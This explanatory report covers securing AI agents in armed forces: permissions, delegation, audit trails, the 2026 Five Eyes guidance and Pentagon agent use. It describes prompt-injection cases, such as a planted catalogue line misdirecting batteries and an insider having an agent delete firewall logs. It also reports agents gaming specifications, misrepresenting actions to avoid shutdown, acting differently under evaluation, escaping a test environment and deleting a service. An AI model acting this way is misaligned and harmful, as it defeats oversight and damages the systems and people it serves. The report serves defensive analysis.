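# Security risks of AI agents in defence: granting permissions and tracing incidents

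## Agents, permissions and attribution in armed forces

An AI agent is a software system, built on a language model, that pursues a goal by planning and using tools with little step-by-step human direction. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI* (2026) maps the roles armed forces want agents to fill: intelligence analysis, planning, logistics and decision-making. Some systems described as agents do less than this definition requires. Thunderforge, a US planning programme, could work as a decision-support system, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* (2026). A decision-support system gathers information and proposes courses of action, and a person decides. A full agent also carries out the action, for example by filing an order or disconnecting a machine from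 the network.

Armed forces that use AI agents need to know what to permit the agents to do and how to trace a failure to a person, a model, a component or an enemy. The two problems are related because the records used to check an agent's permissions are largely the ones an investigator will want after an incident. Most of the public evidence comes from the United States, and the theory of permissions comes mainly from civilian computing.

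### The parts of an agent

*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model at the centre of a loop in which the system plans, acts through tools, examines the results and plans again, using memory to carry information between steps. For security, it helps to separate five parts. The model takes in and produces text. The instructions are text that the operator places ahead of every request. Memory holds notes from earlier steps or tasks. Tools are programs outside the model, such as a database query or an ordering form. Credentials are secret keys or tokens that prove to other systems which agent is calling. To use a tool, the model produces a structured line naming the tool and its arguments. Ordinary software outside the model then runs the call and adds the result to the model's input.

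A hypothetical supply agent serves an army brigade. A sergeant in a maintenance company types that the company needs 40 truck batteries by Friday. The surrounding software combines that sentence with the agent's instructions and its notes on the company's earlier orders, then passes the whole text to the model. The model issues a call to the stock database, which the software runs under the agent's credentials, and the result shows six batteries on hand. A second call finds 90 at a depot, and a third looks up the part number in a contractor's online catalogue. The model then drafts a transfer request for 40. The brigade requires a person to authorise any transfer of more than 25 items, so the software stops and waits at this point, which is called an approval gate. The brigade's logistics captain approves, the depot's system accepts the request, and the supply agent hands the delivery to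 a transport agent, which books space on a truck. Because two agents are passing work between them, they form a multi-agent system.

GovCIO Media's *How Federal Agencies Are Securing Agentic AI with Identity and Zero Trust* announced a discussion among leaders from a Marine logistics group and the US Defense Logistics Agency. The agenda included the risk of adversaries poisoning logistics data.

### Identity, authentication and authorisation

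An identity is the record that names a person, a device or an agent. Authentication is the proof that a request comes from the holder of that identity. Authorisation is the decision whether the holder may do what is requested. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, argues for keeping these separate because each fails differently. For example, a depot's system may correctly authenticate a supply agent without establishing whether the sergeant behind the request is entitled to the batteries. The model's choice of a tool is a proposal, not an authorisation, and other software must check it.

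A permission is a right, enforced by software, to read certain data or take a certain action. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, distinguish permissions from task grants and approvals. In a task grant, a user gives an agent part of the user's own authority under stated conditions. In an approval, a person expressly confirms a sensitive operation or widens the grant. Zhou and Zhang also point out that an agent is not necessarily permitted to use every tool available to it.

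The American government is still working out the first step, which is identifying agents. Breaking Defense's *Agentic AI turning Zero Trust cybersecurity ‘on its head’* (2026) reports that Douglas Cossa, the chief information officer of the US intelligence agencies, said in August 2026 that the government had no unified system across agencies for identifying non-human users. He said agents need something like a digital birth certificate. The Pentagon is also rebuilding its identity system for people. *DISA shops for modernized identity prototype to support shift to zero-trust security* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the department's shared networks, has until September 2027 to provide a system for use up to the secret level. In November 2026, the agency was still looking for a company to build the prototype.

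On the civilian side, the US standards institute NIST published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a paper made up largely of open questions. These include what counts as strong authentication for an agent and how an agent could prove its authority for a specific action. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

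### Least privilege, zero trust and the audit trail

Least privilege is the rule that an agent gets only the permissions its task needs, for only as long as it needs them. An engineer can read a conventional program's code and list what it will access, but an agent chooses its steps as it goes, so nobody has that list in advance. Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, show that predicting the steps would not be enough, because two plans can reach the same goal with very different permissions. The supply agent could forecast the company's battery use from local records, or it could send those records to a contractor's forecasting service. Permissions that fit the second plan exactly would still be excessive, because the first plan doesn't reveal to anyone outside the army how many trucks are out of action. On this view, least privilege has to govern the choice of plan as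 well as each call.

But there is practical pressure to grant agents more permissions, because an agent with few permissions often stops to ask for help, and people adopt agents to avoid that. Cossa complained that his agencies had gone from least privilege to giving an agent "everything it needs to be operating independently."

Zero trust is an approach to network security in which software checks every request against identity, policy and circumstances, even when the request comes from inside the network. NIST's glossary defines a policy decision point as the component that computes whether policy allows a request, and a policy enforcement point as the component that puts the decision into effect. For agents, the enforcement point is the component that allows, blocks or carries out a requested action. A sentence in the agent's instructions, such as "never order more than 25 items without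 asking", is not an enforcement point. The model will usually comply with it, but Surapani and colleagues argue that usual compliance is a useful first filter that cannot replace a check outside the model.

Designers must decide where to put that check. An enforcement point next to the model has access to the sergeant's request for batteries, but it misses any call that takes another route. One inside the depot's system is much harder to bypass, but it often receives only the agent's credentials, with no information about the sergeant or the task. Surapani and colleagues therefore favour enforcement at several layers. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance written jointly with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, warns against checking permissions only once, at start-up, because an attacker can then exploit an "allow"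 decision that is out of date.

An audit trail is a protected record of who or what took each action, when, and under whose authority. For the batteries, an entry reading "supply agent requested 40 units" is not enough. The trail must also link the request to the sergeant, the grant, the captain's approval and the material the agent had read. Even a complete log can mislead. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that when an intruder acts through a trusted agent, the entries look legitimate, which delays detection. Booth and colleagues list tamper-proof logging and tracing each action to a human authorisation among the unresolved issues.

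### The intersection rule

A delegation chain is the sequence of people and agents through which authority for an action passed. In the example it runs from the sergeant to the supply agent to the transport agent. The basic rule for any delegated action is that the effective permissions are the intersection of the requester's rights, the agent's rights and the task's grant:

E = R ∩ A ∩ T

An operation goes ahead only if it belongs to all three sets. The supply agent's sets might look like this.

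| Operation | Sergeant's rights (R) | Agent's rights (A) | Task's grant (T) | In E? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read stock levels | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| File a transfer request | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Cancel a transfer request | yes | yes | no | no |
| Read the convoy schedule | no | yes | yes | no |
| Sign for a delivery | yes | no | yes | no |

So E = {read stock levels, file a transfer request}, and each of the three sets excludes an operation. The grant leaves out cancelling other people's orders because getting batteries does not require it. The grant covers signing for the delivery, but the brigade never gave the agent that right because it wants a human signature on receipts. The grant also includes reading the convoy schedule, since a delivery date would be useful, and the agent can read it because it also serves the brigade's movement planners. But the schedule is secret,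 and the sergeant is not cleared for it. The captain's approval is a condition on filing a transfer request when the quantity exceeds 25, not a fourth set.

Part of this rule is already in commercial use. Microsoft's developer guidance, *Develop delegated permissions strategy*, states that an application acting for a signed-in user may do only what both the user and the application are permitted to do. The rule adds the task's grant because an agent can do many things that its user is entitled to do but did not ask for.

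The same rule applies to longer chains. According to *Agent-ZTA* (2026), the last agent in a chain can have only the authority that every grant along it includes, so each hand-over can narrow authority but never widen it. This is an upper limit, because circumstances may have changed since the grants were made. *DelegateGuard* (2026) attributes much of the danger in multi-agent systems to neglect of this rule, which lets sub-tasks inherit more authority than they need and keep it too long. If the transport agent needs something that the supply agent cannot pass on, the remedy in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) is a new grant from an independent authority.

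The rule does not limit total quantities. If the supply agent may order 40 batteries and starts two helpers, each with permission to order 40, both can stay within their permissions and 80 batteries will arrive. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* therefore requires that the combined budgets of concurrent sub-tasks not exceed the parent's remaining budget. A permission can also be too broad to prevent a particular harm. For example, permission to "file a transfer request" also covers a request to the wrong place. *DelegateGuard* includes a proof that a monitor that ignores content and quantity cannot stop leaks to a permitted destination that outsiders can see. For example, if the agent may send queries to the contractor's catalogue, it can put secrets in them.

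### Confused deputies and prompt injection

Suppose the software skips the sergeant's column and checks only that the agent holds the right and that the task covers it. It still blocks cancelling and signing, but it lets the agent read the convoy schedule. When the sergeant asks when the batteries will come and by which road, the agent looks up the answer and reveals a secret to someone with no right to it. The agent has become a confused deputy, a program with high privileges that is led to misuse them by someone with lower privileges.

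The term "confused deputy" predates language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler had permission to write usage statistics into a protected directory. When a user told it to write debugging output to BILL, another file in that directory, the compiler overwrote the file. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) reduces the pattern to four conditions: the user lacks a privilege, the deputy has it, the user sends a request, and the deputy exercises the privilege as a consequence. The user need not intend any harm, so the pattern includes a sergeant who asks about the road merely out of curiosity. It also arises between agents, when one that lacks a permission asks one that holds it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers language models especially prone to this because their training does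 not generally teach them to question the authority of whoever prompts them.

Prompt injection is text placed in an agent's input so that the agent treats it as an instruction. An attacker can type the text in directly or leave it in a document, email or web page that the agent will later read. The attack works because the operator's instructions, the user's request and the results from tools all reach the model as text, and the model has no dependable way to tell which parts it should obey. Wei and Xiong describe the injected text as data attempting to act as authority, and Zhou and Zhang similarly hold that a document may inform a decision but not authorise one. Suppose the contractor's parts catalogue contains a planted line saying that all battery deliveries now go to a depot in another district. The person who wrote it has no rights in the brigade's systems, but could use the line to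 influence an agent that does. The intersection rule limits the damage, because the agent cannot open the convoy schedule while its access is also restricted by the sergeant's rights. The rule does not prevent the misdirected delivery, because the agent is permitted to file a transfer request. Researchers have been testing ways to keep untrusted text from influencing even permitted actions.

### Three kinds of attribution

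Suppose the agent follows the planted instruction. The captain approves a form that shows the item and the quantity but not the delivery point. The batteries go to the wrong district, so a dozen trucks cannot move when the company gets its orders. Attribution, or finding who or what is to blame, covers three different inquiries here.

Causal attribution means finding which component, input or decision produced the failure. In this case, the causes are the line in the catalogue and the lack of any check of the delivery point against the company's location. Investigators could test this by running the task again with the line removed, but a model's output can vary from run to run, so a single run without the failure would prove little.

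Responsibility attribution means deciding which person or institution must answer for the failure. The captain approved the transfer, but an office designed an approval form that left out the destination, and a commander accepted the agent into service with that form. Which of them is responsible depends on the duties each had, and an audit trail alone will not show those. The trail may even show nothing wrong. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) describes attacks whose result is formally authorised by the system's permissions but contrary to what the organisation wanted, including cases where a person approves without scrutiny an action that the agent has presented as urgent.

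Actor attribution means identifying who carried out or directed a hostile act. If a foreign intelligence service broke into the contractor's website, the evidence identifying it would be outside the brigade, in the contractor's server logs and in what other agencies know about that service's methods. Anthropic made such an attribution when it blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group for a 2025 espionage campaign that used Anthropic's Claude models.

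The three answers are a line of text (the cause), an office or officer (the responsible party) and a foreign state (the hostile actor). Investigators can settle any one of them while the others stay open. If a clerk at the contractor had entered the wrong depot in the catalogue by mistake, there would be no hostile actor to find, but the findings on cause and responsibility would hardly change.

### What is distinctive about defence

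Banks and hospitals face most of these problems too, but some conditions are unique to armed forces, or at least much harsher there.

Classified data complicates permissions because a combination of facts can be secret even when each fact alone is not. The sergeant may be allowed to see stock levels, fuel orders and truck bookings, but an agent that combines them may work out the date of an operation. Surapani and colleagues point out that individually authorised accesses can together reveal information that nobody authorised. The intersection rule does not prevent this because it checks each action separately. Breaking Defense reports that Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, wants need-to-know restrictions enforced on the data itself. That would contain a single mistake better than guarding the network does, but it might not stop an agent from inferring secrets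 from data it is allowed to see.

Armed forces also face more capable adversaries. The Congressional Research Service expects attacks aimed at the agents themselves. A state can spend months studying one brigade's supply agent and compromise a minor contractor just to plant a line of text for the agent to read, an effort few criminals would think worthwhile.

A brigade can send back a shipment of batteries, but some military actions cannot be undone. Once an enemy has read a convoy's route, withdrawing an agent's access does not make the route secret again. Logging and later review are good enough for many office tasks, but irreversible actions need a check beforehand, often an approval gate. These gates become less effective the more they are used, because a captain who has to confirm 200 transfers a day will soon do so mechanically.

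Two sound rules for permissions conflict when communications fail. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* holds that withdrawing a permission must interrupt agents already at work, but an agent cut off by jamming will not receive the withdrawal. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* therefore has every grant expire, and for high-risk powers it recommends short grants with online checking, which a cut-off unit cannot do. Short grants stop the unit's agents working when it may need them most, while long grants mean that a captured or compromised agent may still hold valid authority three days later. Probably no single duration suits every permission. Agents can safely keep permission to read their unit's own stock levels through a week without contact, but perhaps should not keep permission to release ammunition for more than an hour.

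Armed forces have a chain of command in which authority passes through named people with ranks and posts. Commanders can commonly delegate authority but remain responsible for how it is used. This should make delegation chains in software easier to draw, since the human part is already documented. But posts change hands quickly in war. If a captain becomes a casualty, the software needs an up-to-date record of who can now give approval and whether permissions granted under the captain's authority are still valid. An agent has no rank and cannot be court-martialled, so someone in the chain of command must be responsible for what it does.

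## The 2026 security guidance from five countries' cyber agencies

In May 2026, cyber security agencies from the five countries in the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing partnership turned many of these principles into advice for organisations that build or run agents. The Australian Signals Directorate led the work on *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom co-wrote it with two American agencies, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA). CISA helps to protect civilian government networks and critical infrastructure. The NSA is an intelligence agency within the US Department of War that also works to secure military systems.

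The agencies wrote for governments, industry and operators of critical infrastructure, and marked which parts matter most to developers, vendors and operators. In its announcement, the NSA (2026) encouraged organisations in the defence sector to adopt the recommended measures. The guidance is not law, and the agencies warn readers in a disclaimer not to rely on it in any particular circumstance or emergency. A defence ministry could make parts of it binding by writing them into orders or contracts. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) reports that NIST, CISA and the NSA followed in October with ten practices, also voluntary, for handling incidents in which an agent goes rogue.

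The agencies treat an agent as an IT system that belongs under an organisation's existing security rules rather than in a separate discipline. They also suggest asking whether a task needs an agent, since dropping a low-value process may be safer than automating it.

### Five classes of risk

Privilege risks come from giving an agent more access than its work requires. The agencies' examples are a calendar assistant that can read everyone's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. Privilege risks also include stolen identities. If several agents share one key that never changes, a thief who copies it can act as any of them.

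Design and configuration risks are weaknesses that an organisation introduces before the agent starts work. It may connect a third-party component without reviewing its privileges, or run its agents on a network with few internal barriers, where an intruder who takes over one agent can reach others. It may also rely on an out-of-date list of permitted commands.

Behaviour risks arise from what the model does. An agent told to maximise uptime might disable security updates because they require restarts. Engineers call this specification gaming, which means meeting the stated goal in a way that defeats its purpose. The agencies also warn that agents may misrepresent their actions to avoid a shutdown, and may behave differently during evaluation.

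Structural risks come from the connections among agents, tools and outside services. In one of the agencies' scenarios, a small coordination fault leads agents to keep replanning and handing unclear sub-tasks to one another until computing resources run short. Some agents then produce false outputs, others accept them as true, and one picks a malicious tool whose instructions spread through the group. No single bug causes the whole failure. A tool's description can also create risk, because agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions.

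Accountability risks are difficulties in working out afterwards what an agent did and why. Poor accountability can stop an organisation from finding out what misdirected a payment or a truckload of batteries, though it does not cause such errors itself.

The classes overlap. For example, the agencies class the patching agent as a behaviour risk, although it does exactly what someone asked and the fault is in its permissions. Their list is more useful as a checklist for designers than as a way to sort incidents.

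### The procurement agent

In the agencies' scenario for privilege risk, an organisation deploys an agent to approve purchases and correspond with suppliers. For convenience, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contract files, and reviews those permissions only at deployment. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's outputs and trust its actions. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow, gains all the agent's privileges, and uses them to change contracts and approve payments. This triggers no alerts, and the logs record the changes and payments as the trusted agent's actions.

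The agencies do not specify how the attacker gets from the tool to the agent's privileges, and the route affects which checks would help. If the tool stores a copy of the agent's key, the attacker can call the payment system directly, and credentials that expire with each task would make the stolen key nearly useless. If the tool instead returns text containing instructions and the model follows them, identity checks will not catch the attack, because the genuine agent makes the call with its own key.

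Software in front of the payment system can cover both routes by comparing each payment with the agent's current task. If the task is to renew a stationery order, the software refuses a payment to an unknown supplier because it falls outside that task. In terms of the rule E = R ∩ A ∩ T, the organisation had left out T, the task's grant, and had made A, the agent's rights, far too large. Checking the agent's permissions more often would not have stopped the fraudulent payments, because the agent had permission to approve payments.

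An attacker could still inflate a payment that the task covers. To stop that, the organisation needs a person to approve the payment before the money moves, or software that compares it with the signed contract.

### The patching agent

To illustrate behaviour risk, the agencies describe an agent that installs software updates on an organisation's devices and has broad write access across the file system. A malicious insider asks it to apply a security patch on every device and also to clean up the firewall logs. The insider is not in the IT group with administrative rights, but the agent does both because no part of the system checks the request against the requester's rights.

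The missing set here is R. The insider had no right to delete firewall logs, so an enforcement point that applied the intersection rule would have blocked the deletion, however the prompt was worded. It might well have blocked the patch order too, if the IT group alone may issue one.

The organisation could also have prevented the deletion, whoever requested it, by denying the agent write access to firewall logs, which it does not normally need to install a patch. This matters if the malicious insider belongs to the IT group, because the insider's own rights may then include deleting the logs. For such cases, the agencies advise holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed and approved it.

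Firewall logs record connections into and out of a network, so deleting them could hide an intrusion and destroy evidence of who broke in. If the organisation kept a separate record of the agent's instructions and tool calls where the agent could not alter or delete it, that record would still show who requested the deletion.

### The main controls

The agencies want each agent to have its own cryptographic identity. In a typical arrangement, the software running the agent holds a private key, and a trusted registry lists the matching public key and the agent's authorised roles. To authenticate the agent, its software signs a fresh challenge with the private key, and the receiving system verifies the signature without seeing that key. Systems refuse any agent or key missing from the registry, and administrators periodically compare the registry with the agents running. Because each agent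 has a separate key, investigators can trace a log entry to a single agent.

For connections between agents, the agencies recommend mutual TLS, a protocol in which both ends prove their identities. They say this will ensure non-repudiation, which means that a sender cannot later deny having sent a message. That claim is too strong, because TLS protects messages in transit but does not leave a signature on each one that a third party could check later. The agencies' separate advice to sign commands cryptographically would come closer to providing non-repudiation.

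The agencies also recommend that software verify identity and authorisation at every request, using a central policy decision point, and issue credentials for high-impact actions only when they are needed. Checking every request catches problems that a single check at start-up would miss, but it also makes every agent dependent on reaching the central point. The agencies want agents to stop and refer uncertain cases to a person, but they do not discuss what a military unit should do when jamming has cut it off from both that person and the decision point.

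When one agent passes authority to another, the delegation should expire at a set time and leave a recorded grant chain, which lists who gave which permission to whom and until when. An investigator can then trace an action from a sub-agent back to the person who began the task. The agencies would prohibit agents from "initiating unapproved delegation without explicit expiry timers and recorded grant chains". Read literally, this wording allows unapproved delegation as long as it has a timer and a record. An organisation that copies it into its own policy should also require approval.

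Separating roles limits what an attacker can do with one compromised agent. The agencies suggest the roles of orchestrator, reader and actuator but don't define them. For the brigade's battery orders, the orchestrator could plan the work, the reader could open the contractor's catalogue without being able to order, and the actuator could file orders without access to the catalogue. Text planted in the catalogue would then not reach the actuator directly, but the reader could still pass on a false delivery address as ordinary data.

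The agencies propose that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. System designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need a person's approval. The agencies' examples include resetting a system, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. Agreement among agents offers limited protection, because agents built on the same model are likely to share its mistakes, and the agencies warn that a compromised agent can exploit consensus mechanisms.

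The agencies also recommend running agents in enclaves with no write access to logs. Another component, such as the software that carries out tool calls, then has to write the entries, and an attacker who controls the agent cannot erase them. The attacker can still hide important entries among those from thousands of pointless calls. The agencies therefore recommend several independent monitoring systems that check the agents' reports against the system logs.

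The last of the main controls is to expand autonomy gradually. An organisation begins with a few restricted functions or an isolated environment, widens the agent's access as evaluations go well, and takes access back after failures. The agencies set no thresholds, so each organisation has to decide, for example, how long an agent must run without incident before it can approve payments.

Australia has since added similar advice to its government's security manual. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Information security manual September 2026 changes* (2026) lists a new control for a register of each agent's owner, purpose, credentials, tools and permissions. Another control limits an agent's effective permissions to what both the user's access rights and a task-specific authorisation allow, which is close to the intersection rule. The manual also treats outside content as untrusted even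 after software has filtered it. The controls are numbered, which makes compliance easier to check, but they remain recommendations.

### Why the agencies expect accountability to be hard

Rerunning a failed task may not reproduce the failure, because the model's output varies by chance and because the other text in its input or the state of outside systems may have changed. To come close to reproducing the failure, an investigator would need the same version of the model, along with the instructions, the memory and every tool result from the time of the failure.

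Agents can also start sub-agents and secondary tasks that their operators do not see. The agencies illustrate accountability risk with a scenario in which planning, retrieval and execution agents work together on a task such as approving payments, and the outcome is wrong. Perhaps the retrieval agent found an old invoice, the planning agent treated it as current, and the execution agent correctly paid the amount it was given. Each agent's log covers only its own part of the task, and every entry may look reasonable.

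The logs are also very large, because a full record includes long chains of reasoning and all the text that the model read, much of it repetitive. The record may still have gaps, because a tool can act outside the monitored system. The log then includes the agent's call to the tool but not what the tool did next. The agencies recommend monitoring nearly everything, including internal reasoning, while storing it efficiently "without losing critical information", but nobody can be sure before an incident which information will be critical. Researchers have begun to measure how accurately log analysis can find a faulty agent, but the agencies cite no figures.

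For investigations, the agencies recommend Causal Analysis using System Theory (CAST), for which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology publishes teaching materials. Investigators using CAST look beyond the component that broke and examine how people and machines were supposed to control one another and why those controls failed to prevent the loss. In the example of the old invoice, they would ask why the execution agent had no way to check the invoice's date.

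This is a method for finding what caused an incident. The agencies advise organisations to define legal accountability and risk ownership in their own policies. That is sensible, but whoever writes the policy still has to make the difficult decisions about who is responsible.

### The limit to low-risk tasks

The agencies' broadest recommendation is that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". The same guidance opens by observing that agentic systems increasingly operate in the defence sector and "support mission-critical capabilities". An organisation doing critical work could stay within the limit, for instance by using an agent only to sort public maintenance manuals. But the agencies also set approval rules for "high stakes actions", which an agent confined to low-risk tasks should never be in a position to take, so they seem to expect that some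 organisations will exceed the limit.

The agencies also don't make clear whether this limit is permanent or a starting point. In their conclusion, they tell organisations to begin with low-risk tasks and to put containment ahead of efficiency until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature. A permanent limit would leave armed forces with very few uses for agents. A brigade's stock levels are probably sensitive, and it would be hard to call the US Army's network-defence agents low-risk.

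The best argument for the limit is that nobody can yet show that agents are safe to use beyond it. The agencies write that the results of existing evaluations may change with small differences in meaning and that the evaluations only partly capture real conditions, which makes reliable validation of agent security "nearly impossible". An organisation that gives an agent sensitive work therefore has to guess how likely it is to fail, while keeping to the limit at least caps the damage from a failure.

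Events in July 2026 strengthened this argument. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) reported that OpenAI's models had escaped their testing environment, partly by exploiting a previously unknown flaw, and had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The episode shows how capable an agent can be once it exceeds its instructions, though not how OpenAI's products normally behave, because OpenAI had deliberately left off its usual safeguards for the test. An agent that defends a military network needs wide access, so an attacker who took it over would have the defenders' own tools.

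The argument against the limit is that defenders need to move as fast as their adversaries. In June, the heads of the same six agencies warned in the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) that adversaries were already using AI to move faster, and that "Defenders must do the same." Britain's cyber security centre plans to use agents to find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure, according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*. It wants to do so because AI can help adversaries cut reconnaissance and the discovery of vulnerabilities from weeks to minutes. Computer Weekly reports that the agents would not necessarily need human intervention.

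The NCSC, which co-wrote the guidance, is therefore planning a use of agents that is clearly not low-risk. However, Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* lists reliable and explainable AI among the plan's requirements, which is much the same assurance that the six agencies had found lacking.

In a hypothetical case, an intruder needs ten minutes to get from a clerk's laptop to a headquarters' main server, but the officer who must approve disconnecting the laptop takes 20 minutes to respond. Requiring approval helps prevent mistaken disconnections, but here the delay gives the intruder enough time to reach the server.

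Still, faster attacks don't justify as much autonomy for defenders' agents as the June statement might suggest. According to *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026), CISA found in November that attackers' agentic tools increase the speed and scale of intrusions but do not change the techniques or the vulnerabilities involved. Fixing those vulnerabilities in advance protects against both fast and slow attackers. Most of the practical actions in the June statement are similar precautions, such as exposing fewer systems, patching sooner and dealing with unsupported equipment. An agent can help with much of this by finding flaws and drafting fixes for a person to approve.

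Full autonomy is most useful in the minutes after a break-in. Even then, an agent's mistake usually harms a defender more than it would harm an attacker, because the defender has to keep the network running. Dave Chismon of Britain's NCSC likewise argues in *One does not simply defend agentically* that defenders cannot use AI in the same way as attackers.

Armed forces would probably do better to limit agents according to the consequences of each action than to ban whole categories of task. The agencies advise classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and the limits can use these criteria. An agent could disconnect one office laptop without human approval, because an administrator can reconnect it an hour later. A person should decide whether to disconnect a headquarters during an operation, because although the connection is just as easy to restore, the headquarters might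 have needed to send urgent orders during that hour.

The Australian Signals Directorate takes this kind of approach in its September manual, which recommends human approval before "sensitive or high-impact actions" and so implies that agents will sometimes propose them. However, the flat limit still appears in the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's edition of the joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), which the centre last modified in September.

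### Recommendations without measured evidence

The agencies make more than a hundred recommendations but give no measurements for any of them, such as how often attacks succeed with and without a given control, or how much the control slows an agent down.

This matters less for some controls than for others. If an agent has no permission to write to a log, the log's protection does not depend on how the model behaves. Administrators have also long used separate keys, short-lived credentials and least privilege with ordinary software. But they don't know how much useful work an agent can still do under such restrictions.

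Other recommendations depend heavily on how models behave, and without tests they are little more than hypotheses. The agencies suggest filters that detect injected instructions, a second agent that checks new tasks against policy, and trust scores that fall when an agent behaves oddly. Any of these might stop most attacks or only a few. Even a filter that caught 95% of planted instructions could fail against a state that planted 200. Tests are also needed to measure how much human approval helps.

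The agencies acknowledge part of the problem and ask researchers to develop better evaluations and share the findings. But their plan for expanding autonomy already relies on evaluations to decide when an agent is ready for more access.

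## GenAI.mil: agents built by Pentagon staff

The Pentagon gave its whole workforce Agent Designer, a tool for building agents, two months before the six agencies advised organisations to expand autonomy gradually. Agent Designer runs on GenAI.mil, a portal where service members, civilian employees and contractors can use commercial language models. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) opened the portal in December 2025. The office became the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026, but its programmes continue as before, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026).

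Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told staff to make AI part of their "battle rhythm every single day", as Lawfare reports, and use grew quickly. James Mazol, a senior research official, said in September 2026 that roughly 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI when the second Trump administration began, and that 1.7 million had since used GenAI.mil, about half a million of them almost daily, according to Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*. Two days after Mazol spoke, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported a figure that conflicts with his, because a week's users cannot outnumber everyone who has ever used the portal. Mazol's total may have been out of date, because Cameron Stanley, who heads the renamed office, had given the same figure at the end of June, according to Edwards (2026), in *Cameron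 Stanley*.

Until the end of August 2026, the portal offered only Google's Gemini. The Pentagon then added versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and of Grok, as Vincent reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026). Anthropic's Claude is not available on it because of a dispute between the company and the Pentagon over limits on military use.

### Counting the agents

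The Pentagon launched Agent Designer on 10 March 2026. A user describes a task in ordinary language, and the software builds an agent for it, so the user needs no programming skills.

Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a page sponsored by the tool's supplier, Google, reports more than 40,000 custom agents in the first week and more than half a million since. Official statements support the general scale. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026), an unnamed official counted 103,000 agents in mid-April, after less than five weeks, which is compatible with 40,000 in the first. The Department of War's *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies* put the total at "hundreds of thousands" in May, and CDAO (2026) repeated the phrase on 26 June, but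 four days later Stanley spoke only of more than 100,000. Half a million is plausible, but that specific figure still comes from a page the supplier sponsored.

The official who spoke to Breaking Defense also counted 1.1 million sessions, an average of about 11 per agent. A session is one person using one agent once. Since a popular agent can account for thousands of sessions a week, many others had probably been used only once or twice.

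### Saved instructions or agents with tools

Many of these agents are quite simple. *Tinker AI workshop draws overflow crowd* (Highland) describes a July workshop at Tinker Air Force Base where instructors showed staff how to build an agent that answers from a single document, such as the rules on uniforms. Such an agent amounts to a saved set of instructions with a file attached. When someone asks about boots, the software finds the relevant passage and the model writes an answer. The agent doesn't plan or choose among tools, so it doesn't meet the usual definition of an AI agent.

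In *Launch of Agent Designer*, the Department of War promised agents that perform multi-step tasks and draw on various data sources. Breaking Defense reports that popular agents draft after-action reports and estimates of what an operation requires, and that a person is supposed to review each draft. Google's examples in *Gemini for Government* (Kelly, 2026) are also clerical, including award submissions and project checklists. Neither Google nor the Pentagon specified at launch whether an agent could send an email or change a record in another system.

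That omission matters more than the headline count. Breaking Defense cites Amazon's agent Kiro, which reportedly chose to upgrade a service by deleting it and starting again, causing a 13-hour outage. Kiro could do this because it had permission to delete. An assistant that only answers questions can mislead its user or reveal something it shouldn't, but it cannot take down a service. The Pentagon would give a better idea of the risk if it separately counted the agents that can change records or send messages. The US Army's network-defence agents can similarly change the systems they protect.

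### Networks and data

GenAI.mil's agents work on unclassified networks. The portal's models are authorised at Impact Level 5, which Vincent describes as the highest level for cloud services that hold sensitive but unclassified data. That data includes controlled unclassified information, such as personnel files or technical drawings that the government must protect.

The authorisation covers the environment in which the agents run and can't reflect a full security review of each agent. Stanley said in June that the Pentagon's approval process could take up to two years, as Edwards reports, whereas staff built 100,000 agents in about five weeks. Reviewers have approved the servers to hold sensitive data, but that approval doesn't determine which colleague may see which file.

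CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) reports that users can upload files, have the model search them and the web, and keep their chat histories. In June the CDAO also began moving a library of more than 50,000 defence policy documents into the portal. Web access exposes the agents to prompt injection and could let them leak internal files through their search queries.

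In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on classified networks. Mazol said in September that frontier models would spread to the secret and top-secret networks and to special access programmes, which restrict information even more tightly. A careless sharing setting there would expose far more valuable material.

### Inherited rights and shared files

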